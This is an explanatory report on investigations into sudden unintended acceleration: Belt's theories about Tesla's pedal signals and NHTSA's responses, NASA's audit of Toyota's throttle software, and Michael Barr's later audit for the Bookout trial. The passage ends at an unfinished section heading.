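An earlier paper by Belt, from 2018, went wrong because he never had the actual data. A Tesla engineer described a log to a driver over the phone, the driver passed the description on, and Belt drew a graph from it. The graph showed the accelerator reading jumping straight up and staying level, and Belt argued that no human foot could have produced that shape. But NHTSA pointed out that the log sampled the pedal only once a second, which was too infrequent to capture such a shape. Belt had filled in the shape between the samples himself. He also assumed that the pedal sensors and the motor's speed sensor shared a power supply, but Tesla's design documents gave them separate ones.

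### The crashes without data

If the 99 crashes without data differ from the 118 with data, the results for those 118 could be misleading. The agency's breakdown by location is a partial check for such differences.

| Location | Crashes | Share with data |
|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 114 | 54% |
| Driveway | 46 | 57% |
| Traffic light | 20 | 55% |
| Parking garage | 12 | 58% |

The gaps are spread evenly, which suggests they mostly reflect how NHTSA collected its data. Many of the complaints without data reached the agency only after the review had begun. If the crashes with data are a fair sample, finding no vehicle fault in about 115 of them means, with 95 percent confidence, that such faults caused fewer than about 3 percent of crashes, or no more than two or three of the 99.

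This calculation fails if the cause of a crash also affects whether the record survives. For instance, a collapse of the car's low-voltage supply might disrupt the pedal electronics and stop the recorder from saving its file. Nothing in the 2021 decision suggests that this happened, but investigators cannot detect such a failure by counting only surviving files.

NHTSA also depended on Tesla for the logs and for the circuit details it used to reject Belt's theories. In the Atlanta case, it could partly check Tesla's data against an EDR report from the petitioner. The report agreed with Tesla's log and video about the steering, and with the log about the speed and the accelerator. To falsify the log, Tesla would have had to match a file that someone else already had. The decision does not give the number of other crashes for which NHTSA had an EDR report from outside Tesla. Where it had none,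 its conclusion depends more on trusting Tesla.

### A fault upstream of the record

A car's log and its event data recorder (EDR) can both be wrong even when they accurately record the data they receive. Both get their accelerator reading from the drive unit, which uses the same reading to set the torque. If an error enters the reading before the drive unit uses it or passes it on, the car will surge and both records will show the driver pressing the pedal. Engineers call this a common-mode fault. Toyota's recorders came under similar suspicion in the *Bookout* trial of 2013, and an AI agent's trace has the same weakness if the harness that caused the error also writes the trace.

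Belt later put forward a theory of this kind in *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), a paper supporting his own petition to NHTSA. He proposes a way for the accelerator reading to rise with no foot on the pedal.

The proposal concerns the converters. A converter turns a voltage into a count, and the computer has to know how many volts each count is worth. Belt thinks that it finds out by measuring a reference voltage that should always be 1.65 volts:

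volts per count = 1.65 ÷ (count for the reference)

pedal voltage = (count for the pedal sensor) × (volts per count)

Suppose the reference drops to a fifth of its proper value at the instant the computer measures it. The count for the reference is a fifth of what it should be, so the computer treats every count as worth five times its true voltage. With no foot on the pedal, the first sensor gives 0.68 volts, which the computer now reads as 3.4. A full press gives 4.0 volts, so the computer calculates that the pedal is pressed (3.4 − 0.68) ÷ (4.0 − 0.68), or about 82 percent, of the way down.

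Tesla's check that the first sensor's voltage is still twice the second's would not catch a fault that multiplies both voltages by the same factor. If the signals start at 0.68 and 0.34 volts, multiplying both by five gives 3.4 and 1.7 volts, and the ratio is still exactly two. The check would catch a fault that added 1 volt to both, because the signals would become 1.68 and 1.34 volts.

Belt blames the dip on the power steering, which draws a large current when the driver turns the wheel sharply at low speed. The dip would last less than a thousandth of a second, but the wrong scale would remain until the next calibration, which might be minutes later. His circuit details come from Damien Maguire, an engineer who took the Model 3's drive electronics apart and found a 1.65-volt signal connected to all four converters. Belt had not seen Tesla's code. He inferred that it uses this signal to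 set the scale, based on what the chip allows and what its manufacturer recommends.

Some of the evidence fits both Belt's theory and pedal error. Most of the crashes in the 2021 review happened while the driver was turning the wheel a long way, which Belt would expect, but people also turn the wheel a long way when they park.

The size of the pedal readings is more informative. By Belt's figures, a reading between 85 and 100 percent requires the reference to fall to between about 0.32 and 0.28 volts. A shallower dip gives a lower reading, about 20 percent at half the proper voltage and about 61 percent at a quarter. A deeper dip would push the signal above its normal maximum, and by Belt's own account of the safety checks, the computer would then raise an alert and limit the torque. But he expects the reference to fall very close to zero. If voltage dips were the cause, investigators should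 see readings scattered across the whole range, along with many alerts. NHTSA found readings of 85 percent or more in nearly every crash, which is easy to explain if drivers were stamping on the accelerator, thinking it was the brake. Mild surges might cause fewer crashes and so fewer complaints, but a surge with a reading of 61 percent would still be strong enough to drive a car through a garage door.

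The brake records are even harder to reconcile with the theory. The brake has its own switch, and the log for the Atlanta crash also includes brake fluid pressure. An error in scaling the accelerator signal should not erase either of these. If drivers had been braking while a false accelerator reading drove the car, the logs should show both pedals pressed, and the override should have cut the torque. But the logs show no braking in 90 percent of the crashes. Belt's mechanism could still explain a two-second crash in which the driver had her foot on neither pedal and no time to react, but it does not support the accounts of the many drivers who say they were pressing the brake all along.

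Knowing whether Tesla's second processor, which monitors the pedal signals, uses its own converter and reference would largely settle the matter. If it does, it should detect the false reading. Belt believes that the check runs on the same chip with the same calibration, in which case it would repeat the error.

Belt's petition also asked NHTSA to make the calibration values available to owners through the EDR, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Tesla Hacker Exposes Design Failure Causing Sudden Unintended Acceleration (SUA)*. This is a good idea even if his theory is wrong, because the values would test it directly. A normal value recorded for a crash would rule out his mechanism in that crash, and a value near a fifth of normal would be strong evidence for it.

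### The denial of December 2026

NHTSA took almost three and a half years to answer the petition, closing it on December 4, 2026, after reviewing Belt's material, consumer complaints and information from Tesla. Lee-Jones reports that it found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis with reports of sudden unintended acceleration". This finding is about specific causation, because the agency did not link the proposed fault to the crashes it examined. That is narrower than concluding that the fault could never occur.

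Press reports disagree about how many incidents the agency examined. Two articles on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 give different figures. *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026) gives 23 incidents, all with the driver in manual control. *车主都说踩了刹车，数据里电门踩到95%* (2026) gives 336 complaints and 61 crashes with recorded data. The second article says that in 38 of the 61 crashes, the driver insisted they had braked but the data showed no braking.

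The second set of figures probably mixes different decisions. The article presents the denial as a ruling on one-pedal driving, in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car, but that was the subject of a separate petition about Tesla's controls, which NHTSA denied in March. The article also reports that the accelerator was at 85 percent or more in 97 percent of crashes, which exactly matches the 2021 decision. The figure of 38 drivers would measure how often sincere testimony conflicts with recorded data, but it cannot safely be attributed to the December decision.

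### Evidence that bypasses the pedal sensor

To check whether the accelerator reading is false, investigators need evidence that does not pass through the same electronics. Video may show whether the brake lights came on. Skid marks can show that the wheels were braking hard, although anti-lock brakes often leave only faint ones. A violent impact can press the pattern of a pedal into the sole of a shoe.

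Police combined several kinds of evidence after the crash near Seoul City Hall on July 1, 2024. A 68-year-old man had driven out of a hotel car park, gone the wrong way down a one-way street and killed nine people. He told police that the brake pedal had gone hard and that the car would not stop. A month later, police announced the results of a forensic examination. The car's event data recorder (EDR) showed an accelerator reading that reached 99 percent and no braking in the five seconds before the crash. Street cameras showed no brake lights as the car sped along, and the sole of the driver's right shoe had a mark that matched the accelerator pedal. A Seoul court convicted him in 2025.

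The 99 percent accelerator reading could be false, but a false reading could not turn off the brake lights or mark a shoe. The unlit brake lights alone would not prove that the driver wasn't braking, because someone pushing on a jammed pedal might not move it far enough to close the switch. The mark on the shoe shows that his foot was on the accelerator, but only at the moment of an impact. The cameras cover more of the journey, so the two pieces of evidence are stronger together than either is alone. In an electric car, brake lights can also come on when the motor slows the car, so lit ones do not prove that the driver was braking, though unlit ones are still good evidence that he was not.

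Recorded data are well suited to showing whether the driver or the car's automation called for the speed. That was the dispute over the fatal crash in Katy, Texas. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver overrode the Autopilot driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. According to NHTSA, only an outside force such as a foot can change the pedal's position, so if Autopilot alone had called for the speed, the data should show torque while the accelerator reads zero. The driver could therefore be wrong that Autopilot set the speed even if it was on, as the driver said.

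The 100 percent reading still came through the pedal sensors and their converters, so footage of the brake lights or a mark on the driver's shoe would strengthen the finding. A camera pointed at the pedals would be better than either, because it would show which pedal his foot was on throughout.

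## What did NASA's audit of Toyota's throttle software find?

In 2010, NASA's engineers read Toyota's throttle software to find out whether it could open the throttle by mistake. A car's recorder can't show this, so somebody has to read the software.

### The recalls and the remaining complaints

On August 28, 2009, a Lexus ES350 ran out of control near San Diego and four people died. The car was a dealer's loaner, and its floor mat came from a larger model. NHTSA investigators found the accelerator pedal melted onto the mat. Three days earlier, the mat had trapped the pedal while another customer was driving the car.

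Toyota responded that October by recalling 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace their pedals, and it added 1.1 million more in January 2010. That month it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them already in the first recall, because friction inside the pedal could make it stick.

Both defects are mechanical and explain why a car might keep accelerating after the driver releases the accelerator, but not the more common complaint that the car surged while the driver was braking to park. Some people blamed the electronic throttle control that Toyota had introduced on the Camry in the 2002 model year. NHTSA had closed one investigation of Toyota's electronics without finding a defect and turned down five petitions, but witnesses at congressional hearings in early 2010 questioned whether it had the expertise to find an electronic fault. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois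 University, testified that he had made some Toyotas accelerate by deliberately introducing faults. In March 2010, NHTSA asked NASA for help.

### How NASA looked for a fault

The study took ten months and focused on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine, which had a high rate of complaints and shared parts with older and newer Camrys. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), the main report on the study, the engineers presumed that a flaw existed and worked out from the complaints that it would have to open the throttle by more than 25 degrees for seconds or minutes, leave no trouble code (the record a car's computer stores when it detects a fault), and then not happen again.

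The engineers drew fishbone diagrams, in which the head of the fish is the failure and each bone is a possible cause. They made separate diagrams for the pedal, the throttle, the cruise control and the idle speed, then tested the more plausible causes on bench simulators and on cars.

The program had more than 280,000 lines. A software team spent four months on it, using three main methods:

- Static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The team used several tools because each one tends to catch errors that the others miss.
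- Model checking, in which a tool explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the program. This is good at finding rare combinations that ordinary testing overlooks. The team built such models for the parts that read the pedal and drive the throttle motor.
- Simulation of the control logic from pedal to throttle, which the team checked against real Camrys.

The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* explains that the team worked on Toyota's computers, in a Toyota building and a law firm's offices, and could not take the code away. The comments in the code were in Japanese. Toyota's engineers met the team several times a day and flew in specialists to answer questions. This made the work much faster, but it also meant NASA learned a good deal about the system from the company it was investigating.

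NASA also tested for electromagnetic interference, which could in principle disturb a circuit briefly and leave no trace. The engineers exposed six Camrys, all bought from people who had complained, to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre. Carmakers typically certify their cars at about 30 volts per metre. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

In one test, the engineers opened the throttle of a 2007 Camry by separating the two pedal signal wires from their bundle and injecting an oscillating voltage into both. The engine ran at up to 5,000 revolutions per minute, and the computer stored no trouble code. NASA concluded that nothing in ordinary use would put such a signal on those two wires alone. The test still shows that the computer would accept a false pedal signal if something produced one.

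### What the study left out

The software team had code for other model years and for six-cylinder engines, but not enough time to study it closely. The analysis NASA describes covered the program on the main processor. A second chip reads the sensors, passes their values to the main processor, and can cut off the throttle motor. The second chip's program became important later, when software expert Michael Barr audited Toyota's code for people suing the company.

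None of the six cars in the interference tests was a 2005 model, although two 2004 Camrys belonged to the same hardware generation. NASA did not study Toyota's factories either. A manufacturing fault might affect only one batch of parts, and without a car that repeatedly accelerated on its own, the engineers could not tell which batch to examine. They also left out accessories that owners had added, such as remote starters, and could not observe signals inside the engine computer while it was running.

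Some of the software work was unfinished when the four months ended. The team tried to calculate the longest time each task could take, because a task that overruns might delay throttle control. The functions it managed to analyse used less than 10 percent of the time available to them. But the tool could analyse only one task at a time, and in the car many tasks interrupt one another.

Another unresolved issue was recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each call uses more of a fixed area of memory called the stack, and if the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data. Programmers of safety-critical systems therefore usually avoid recursion. Toyota's tool put the largest possible stack at 1,688 bytes but could not account for recursion, so Toyota allowed 4,096 bytes to be safe. The company reported that recursion could happen only once on any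 path through the code. NASA traced one function by hand and found that recursion happened twice, which Toyota's engineers confirmed. Other recursive functions were not analysed.

NASA thought a failure of this kind would most likely restart the processor. A restart should be harmless, because it takes about a tenth of a second and the throttle motor has no power during that time. However, Toyota had supplied results from only one test of what the car does during a restart, and NASA recommended more tests.

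### Two faults in the pedal

NASA found only two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code. One was a software malfunction in the main processor, which the monitoring system would also have to miss. The team found no path through the code that would cause such a malfunction. The other was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal.

Toyota's accelerator pedal had two sensors, and the computer compared their voltages. For the computer to treat a fault as a real press of the pedal, the fault had to change both voltages together, as in Belt's theory about Tesla's converters. Two partial short circuits could together do this. The first connects the two signal wires to each other. The second connects one of them to the 5-volt supply, which raises the voltage on that wire and, through the first short, on the other wire too.

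Each short must have a resistance within a narrow range, and the shorts must occur in the right order. Otherwise the computer detects a fault. If it still registers one sensor as valid, it enters a "limp-home" mode that limits the throttle opening to about 15 degrees above idle and closes the throttle when the driver brakes. Gilbert had demonstrated one version of the two-fault scenario, and NASA confirmed that it works.

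NASA also found one of the scenario's two faults in a real car. It took apart a faulty pedal from a complainant's Camry and found a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow out of tin plating and conducts electricity. The whisker connected the two signals with a resistance of 248 ohms. A second whisker was growing from a 5-volt terminal but had not reached the signal terminal beside it. If it had, the pedal might have had both faults, though the second short would also have needed the right resistance. Pedals that had not failed had whiskers in similar places.

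The single short did not make the car run away. When the engineers reproduced it in a 2005 Camry, the car responded jerkily to a slow press of the pedal, and the throttle always closed when they released the pedal. NHTSA found that four of 831 complaints about Camrys matched or might have matched this fault. All four drivers took their cars in for repair, and none had crashed.

| Fault | Effect | Trouble code |
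|---|---|---|
| Two pedal shorts with the right resistances, in the right order | Throttle can open wide with no foot on the pedal | None |
| One short between the pedal signals, in cars built before 2007 | Jerky response, with the throttle jumping by up to 15 degrees as the driver presses | Usually |
| Faults in idle, transmission, stability or throttle control | Throttle opens less than 5 degrees above idle | Sometimes none |
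| Cruise control fault | Acceleration of up to 0.06 g | Sometimes none |

The smaller faults may explain some complaints about surging or a fast idle, but they can't explain a car that overpowers its brakes. NHTSA found that about 8.5 pounds of force on the brake pedal, close to what drivers normally use at a stop, would hold a six-cylinder Camry still with the throttle 5 degrees above idle.

### Looking for near misses

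The best argument against the two-fault scenario is that near misses should show up in Toyota's warranty records. Most shorts would have the wrong resistance to escape detection, so they would set a trouble code. If one short in a hundred escaped detection, the computer should catch 99 for each hidden one, and many of those 99 should be in the records.

NHTSA searched the warranty claims for 3.4 million Camrys with electronic throttles and found 404 involving trouble codes for the pedal signals. In 332 of these, the computer had stored the code for a disagreement between the two signals. Only 22 of the 332 came from cars built from 2007 onwards, which had a newer kind of sensor and in which a first short was most likely to go unnoticed. If the one-in-a-hundred figure were right, 22 detected shorts would imply about 0.2 hidden ones, and a car with a hidden short would still need a second fault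 before it accelerated on its own.

NASA's own findings weaken this argument in a few places. In the newer pedals, some first faults might be invisible to both the computer and a mechanic's diagnostic tool, so a lack of trouble codes is weak evidence that they are rare. The second fault should still produce near misses, though, because it too has to fall within a narrow range. In the older pedals, disconnecting the battery erased the code for a fault the computer had already detected, and the code did not come back even though the 248-ohm short was still in place. Warranty records also cover only about the first three years of a car's life, and a whisker may take longer than that to grow.

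These gaps make the risk hard to quantify, but the two-fault scenario could explain a substantial share of the complaints only if the gaps hid a great many near misses.

### The state of the code

NASA's tools produced thousands of warnings about Toyota's code. One tool, CodeSonar, reported 962 places where the program might write past the end of a block of memory. Such tools raise many false alarms, and when the team reviewed the warnings, it found none that would lead to unintended acceleration. In one confirmed case, the program put 17 bytes into a space for 16, which had no harmful effect.

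Toyota's programmers often broke the company's own coding rules. One rule requires every "switch" statement, which chooses between several actions, to include a default action for unexpected values. At least 105 of the 343 switch statements lacked one. Toyota also allowed practices that NASA's rules for spacecraft software discourage. NASA prefers functions of no more than about 75 lines, because longer ones are hard to check. Toyota's code had 200 functions above that limit, and the longest was 740 lines.

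The most serious weakness was probably the program's use of memory. All its tasks shared one memory space, and any task could read or change 82 percent of the data objects. A mistake in one task could therefore corrupt a value that another depended on. To rule this out, someone would have had to inspect how every task used each value. NASA noted that the memory could correct some hardware errors, and that the program stored a second, inverted copy of certain important values, including those that control the throttle, to detect corruption.

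Breaking a coding rule makes a program harder for people and tools to check thoroughly, even though the violation is not itself a bug. When programmers ignore such rules, an auditor who finds no dangerous bug has less reason to be confident that there isn't one. By one measure, the code still looked respectable. The tool Coverity gave 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and NASA regards a figure near or below 1 as a sign of well-managed development.

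### The regulator's own evidence

NHTSA published a companion report to NASA's. It had received 426,911 complaints of all kinds between January 2000 and early March 2010, and it identified 9,701 about unintended acceleration, 3,054 of which involved Toyotas. Publicity inflated the Toyota figure, as it had for Audi. About 71 percent of the Toyota complaints arrived after Toyota announced the floor-mat recall in October 2009, and many described incidents that were more than a year old.

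If the electronics were to blame, complaints should have risen when each model switched to an electronic throttle. NASA found no consistent rise across Toyota's models. There were 110 complaints about the 1998–2001 Camry, which had a mechanical throttle, and 544 about the 2002–2006 Camry, which had an electronic one. These totals are not adjusted for how many cars of each kind were on the road or for how long, and a well-publicised investigation of the newer Camry in 2004 had prompted more complaints.

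Even a real increase would not prove an electronic fault, because the pedals changed in the same year. In the cars NHTSA measured, the 2002 redesign put the accelerator closer to the brake and made the two pedals feel more alike. NHTSA had no evidence that this caused more mistakes but acknowledged the possibility.

By the end of 2010, NHTSA had also received 75 complaints about fatal crashes, involving 93 deaths. It traced only one of these crashes, the one in San Diego, to a vehicle fault, along with another fatal crash that was not among the complaints. Both involved trapped pedals. Only 21 of the 75 complaints specifically alleged unintended acceleration, and police suspected alcohol or drugs in 12. For most of the others, NHTSA found little evidence either way. The count of 93 is therefore very weak evidence of how many people Toyota's electronics might have killed, and many of these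 crashes should be classed as "undetermined".

NHTSA's comparison of warranty claims was less informative than its search for near misses. Camry owners made claims on throttle-related parts at a rate of 0.7 percent, compared with 25 percent in an earlier investigation of Volvo throttles that ended in a recall. The low rate makes a widespread defect in Toyota's parts unlikely, but a rare fault that leaves no trace would not show up in warranty claims.

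The strongest evidence came from event data recorders. Between March and August 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas after crashes allegedly involving unintended acceleration.

| Result of inspection | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| Pedal trapped by a floor mat | 1 |
| Probable pedal misapplication | 39 |

In 29 of the 39 probable pedal errors, the recorder showed no braking, and in another 6 the driver braked only in the last second or at the moment of impact. In 35 of the 39, the driver held the accelerator down or kept pressing it harder. As with the Teslas, a false pedal signal could explain the accelerator readings but not the lack of braking.

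Forty crashes is a small sample for ruling out a rare fault. It also could not include the 2005 Camry, the car NASA had studied most closely, because that car's recorder stored nothing from before a crash. NASA's code review and NHTSA's recorder data therefore come largely from different cars, and nobody could compare the 2005 Camry's software with a record of how drivers had used the pedals.

### From "not found" to "no cause"

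NASA's engineers concluded that Toyota's electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. But they wrote that a lack of proof that the system had caused unintended acceleration "does not vindicate the system".

Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, was much more definite when the reports came out on February 8, 2011. He announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was "no electronic-based cause", according to Work Truck's *DOT Finds No Electronic Flaws in Toyotas Cause Unintended Acceleration* (2011). Toyota said it hoped the study would "put to rest unsupported speculation" about its throttles.

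NHTSA's summary had already left out some of NASA's qualifications. NASA wrote that, with the tools it had used, it did not find software defects that "unilaterally" cause unintended acceleration. NHTSA wrote that NASA had found no flaws in the code that would cause it. Because of the word "unilaterally", NASA's statement did not cover bugs that are dangerous only in combination with a hardware fault. NASA did not start building a test system that could search for such combinations until July 2010, a month before the software study ended, and the system produced only intermediate results.

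NHTSA and NASA were also answering different questions. NHTSA needs far more than a remote possibility with no known cases to order a recall, so for its purposes there was no electronic defect. LaHood turned this into a claim about what Toyota's electronics could do, and the study did not support that claim.

However, NASA's refusal to vindicate the system isn't evidence against Toyota. NASA said it refused because modern cars are too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove their software free of errors. That is true of every carmaker's software, including software that has never caused harm to anybody.

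### Outside reviews

Safety Research & Strategies interviewed outside electronics experts for *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), which criticised both agencies. It also commissioned Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA’s Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), which tried to reproduce NHTSA's statistics. The check was worthwhile because the case against the two-fault scenario depends heavily on warranty records. When NHTSA published its report, it was withholding the detailed records while it considered a request to keep them confidential, so readers largely had to trust its analysis.

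The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, reviewed the affair in 2012 at NHTSA's request. Their report, *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, covers both the old Silver Book criteria and the 2011 Toyota report. The committee judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's electronic throttles. It relied on NASA's work and did not audit the code again, so its agreement is not a second, independent test of the software. But the committee found it troubling that NHTSA had needed NASA's help to give the public a convincing answer about the safety of car electronics.

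## Why did a second audit of Toyota's software reach a different conclusion?

In October 2013, a jury in Oklahoma City heard the results of a second audit of Toyota's throttle software and found the company liable for a fatal crash. Michael Barr, who led this audit, saw code that NASA's engineers had not examined, had about four times as long for his audit, and worked for people who were suing Toyota. He also had to say what had probably caused one crash, whereas NASA had looked for a fault that could explain a large number of complaints.

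### The crash on the exit ramp

In September 2007, Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry with her friend Barbara Schwarz, 70. According to her lawyer's opening statement, reported by Claims Journal (2013), the car sped out of control and she could not stop it. It ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died, and Bookout took five months to recover.

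Toyota blamed pedal misapplication. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) reports that the company's lawyer suggested Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and found the right pedal too late. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the plaintiffs.

The jury had no recorded data on how Bookout used the pedals. *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that the car had no black box, whereas NHTSA had found that the 2005 Camry had a recorder but that it stored nothing from before a crash.

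Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that Bookout applied the parking brake, and that the right rear tyre left a 150-foot skid mark and the left rear tyre a 25-foot one. Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said the marks showed that she was braking and that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away".

The marks show that she was trying to stop, but the parking brake has its own control, so they don't show which pedal her right foot was on. A driver who is pressing the accelerator and thinks her brakes have failed may well reach for the parking brake. One of the plaintiffs' experts also concluded that the car would have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. That is evidence that the throttle was open, but either a software fault or a foot on the accelerator could have opened it.

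### What Barr's team could see

Barr is a consultant on embedded software, the programs inside products such as cars and pacemakers. He writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) that lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him in 2011, and that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012. They read the code in a secure room in Maryland, where guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, or wore a belt or watch.

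According to Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his team had access for about 18 months to the throttle code for several Toyota and Lexus models from roughly 2002 to 2010. They ran parts of it in a simulator and arranged tests in real Camrys. They also studied the operating system, which decides when each part of the program runs, and the program on the monitor chip, which checks the main processor.

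Even Toyota had never reviewed the monitor chip's program. The supplier Denso had written it, and a Toyota engineer testified that Toyota did not receive the source code.

Barr's full report is more than 800 pages long and confidential, so outsiders can judge his work only from the testimony and the slides. These leave out some details, including the name of the most important part of the program.

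### How one dead task could hold the throttle open

The main processor in the 2005 Camry ran 24 tasks, small programs that take turns using the processor. For each task, the operating system stored one bit in memory, a 0 or 1 that marked whether the task was active. If that bit changed from 1 to 0, the operating system would stop running the task. Barr called this "task death", and it would last until the computer restarted.

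Radiation or an electrical disturbance can accidentally change a bit in memory, which is called a bit flip. Toyota had told NASA that the 2005 Camry's memory could correct such errors, but Barr testified that it could not.

The other is a software bug that writes to the wrong place in memory. Barr was particularly concerned about stack overflow, in which a program outgrows its stack and overwrites other data. Toyota told NASA that the stack would fill at most 41 percent of the space available. Barr calculated 94 percent, because Toyota's figure left out about 350 functions and the memory that the operating system uses when it switches between tasks. That leaves about 250 bytes for recursion, which neither figure includes. The memory just past the stack belonged to the operating system, so an overflow could damage the data that kept the tasks running. Barr's figure is a worst case, and his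 slides do not report an overflow in a car on the road.

The most important task, known at the trial as Task X, read the accelerator pedal, calculated how far to open the throttle, and ran the cruise control. It stored the throttle command in a global variable, a value that any part of the program can read or change. A separate task read that value and drove the throttle motor. If Task X stopped running, the command would stay at its last value and the motor task would keep using it, so pressing or releasing the accelerator would do nothing.

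Toyota's program had several protections against this kind of failure, but Barr found a gap in each.

- **Duplicate values.** NASA believed that the program kept a second copy of the throttle command, but Barr found no second copy of it, or of the operating system's data about tasks.
- **Safety checks on the main processor.** Task X itself contained the checks that were supposed to limit the throttle or shut off the engine. Most trouble codes depended on it too, so its death could disable the checks and also prevent the car from recording a fault.
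- **The watchdog.** This is a hardware timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. In a sound design, the software resets the timer only after confirming that every task is running. In the Camry, a routine triggered by the processor's clock reset the timer, and it went on doing so after most tasks had died.
- **The monitor chip.** It compared its own brake signal with the one the main processor sent back, a test known as the brake echo check. If Task X was dead, the two signals would disagree as soon as the driver pressed or released the brake. The chip would then close the throttle within about 0.2 seconds and stall the engine about three seconds later.

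The echo check worked only when the brake signal changed. If the driver was already braking when Task X died, the monitor chip would not react until she took her foot completely off the brake, which few drivers would think to do in a runaway car. Barr proposed a simpler rule, under which the chip would restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the chip had enough spare capacity to do this at no extra cost per car.

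### Killing tasks in real cars

Testers checked the theory by stopping tasks in Camrys. In one test, they stopped Task X with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour. The throttle stuck open, and the car accelerated to more than 90 miles per hour. No safety check triggered during about 30 seconds of unwanted acceleration.

In another test, the task died while the car was going about 45 miles per hour with the brake lightly pressed. For more than 30 seconds, the accelerator had no effect and none of the safety checks acted. The monitor chip intervened only when the driver's foot came completely off the brake.

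Barr's slides also list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died on its own. In 15 cases, at least one test ended without the car detecting the death. The watchdog detected only one. This is less serious than it sounds, because eight of the 15 tasks each control the spark in a single cylinder, and losing one should make the engine run badly rather than speed up. But some of the results come from tests by Toyota's own expert, so they are hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile team.

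The tests are good evidence of general causation. If Task X stops running while the throttle is open, the throttle can stay open and the car may store no trouble code. Because the testers stopped Task X themselves, the tests don't measure how often it stops in ordinary driving. NASA's voltage test on the pedal wires had the same limitation.

### Koopman's evidence on safe design

Koopman had not seen the source code. He used Toyota's documents and NASA's report to testify about how engineers should design a system that can kill people. His main criticism was of single points of failure, parts that can make the whole system dangerous if they alone fail. According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he told the jury that any safety-critical system with a single point of failure is unsafe and defectively designed.

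In the Camry, the signals from both pedal sensors went through the same converter on one chip. Many safety checks also ran on the processor they were checking. Koopman compared this to proofreading your own paper, where some typos always get through. He wanted two computers with separate inputs that would compare their results and shut down or restart if they disagreed.

In his 2014 lecture, Koopman estimated how often random hardware faults would occur. He took a rate of 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip, and assumed that 430,000 Camrys from one model year would each run for an hour a day:

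430,000 cars × 365 hours = 157 million hours a year

157 million hours × 0.2 faults per million hours = about 31 faults a year

The calculation is a good reason to design for faults that seem too rare to worry about, but it is much less useful for estimating how many Camrys accelerated on their own. The rate of 0.2 is a rough figure for chips in general. Only some of those faults would affect the throttle, and safety checks would catch many of them. At the trial, Koopman mentioned a paper in which such checks might catch 19 out of 20 faults. That would leave one or two of the original 31 faults a year, including those unrelated to the throttle.

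Koopman also criticised how Toyota had developed the software. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) had published guidelines for safe automotive software in the mid-1990s. They were voluntary, and Koopman accepted that Toyota could have used something equally rigorous, but he saw no sign that it had. An internal document from 2007 marked several steps for checking software with the words "no knowledge at Toyota".

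MISRA also has rules for writing C code. NASA checked Toyota's code against 35 of them and found 7,134 violations, while Barr checked it against the full set and found 81,514. Safety Research & Strategies reports an industry rule of thumb that 30 violations produce about one major bug. By that rule, the Camry's engine software would have more than 2,700 major bugs, which is hard to believe of a program that ran in so many cars. Koopman traces the figure to Toyota data on infotainment software, so it may not apply to engine control. The violations are evidence of poor discipline, but nobody can tell from their number whether the throttle opened by itself.

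### From a possible fault to this crash

Barr concluded that the death of Task X had more likely than not caused Bookout's crash. Nothing in the source code could show where her foot had been, so he had to rely on other evidence:

- The car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle was closed.
- There was testimony, which his slides attribute to Schwarz, that the driver was alert and using the brakes.
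- Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal.
- Inspectors found no mechanical fault.

Barr argued by elimination, as the Silver Book did in 1989, but he ruled out the driver and was left with the software. The floor mat and mechanical faults were fairly easy to rule out. Pedal misapplication was much harder to rule out, and the evidence against it was weak. Schwarz could tell that her friend Bookout was trying to stop, but she may not have been able to tell which pedal Bookout was pressing.

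Barr also thought it significant that the car sped up when Bookout pumped the brakes. He reasoned that someone pumping the brake may never release it fully, so the echo check would not act. Pumping with the throttle open also uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. Koopman cites NHTSA measurements in which drivers needed about 15 to 44 pounds of force to hold a car against a wide-open throttle with this assistance, and an average of 175 pounds without it. But Toyota said Bookout had pumped the accelerator believing it was the brake, which would also make the car speed up.

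Barr acknowledged that he could not be completely certain which software defect was responsible. He blamed this partly on Toyota's design, because restarting the car clears the fault and leaves no record of it. That criticism is fair, and it explains why there was no direct evidence of a dead task. But the lack of a record is not evidence that a task died, because a car with working software would have left no such record either.

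His method for finding similar incidents had the same problem. He looked for cases with no apparent mechanical cause, in which drivers and witnesses described unintended acceleration and no evidence pointed to pedal error. A case in which the driver unknowingly pressed the wrong pedal would normally meet all of these criteria if the car had no useful recorder.

### The case against Barr's conclusion

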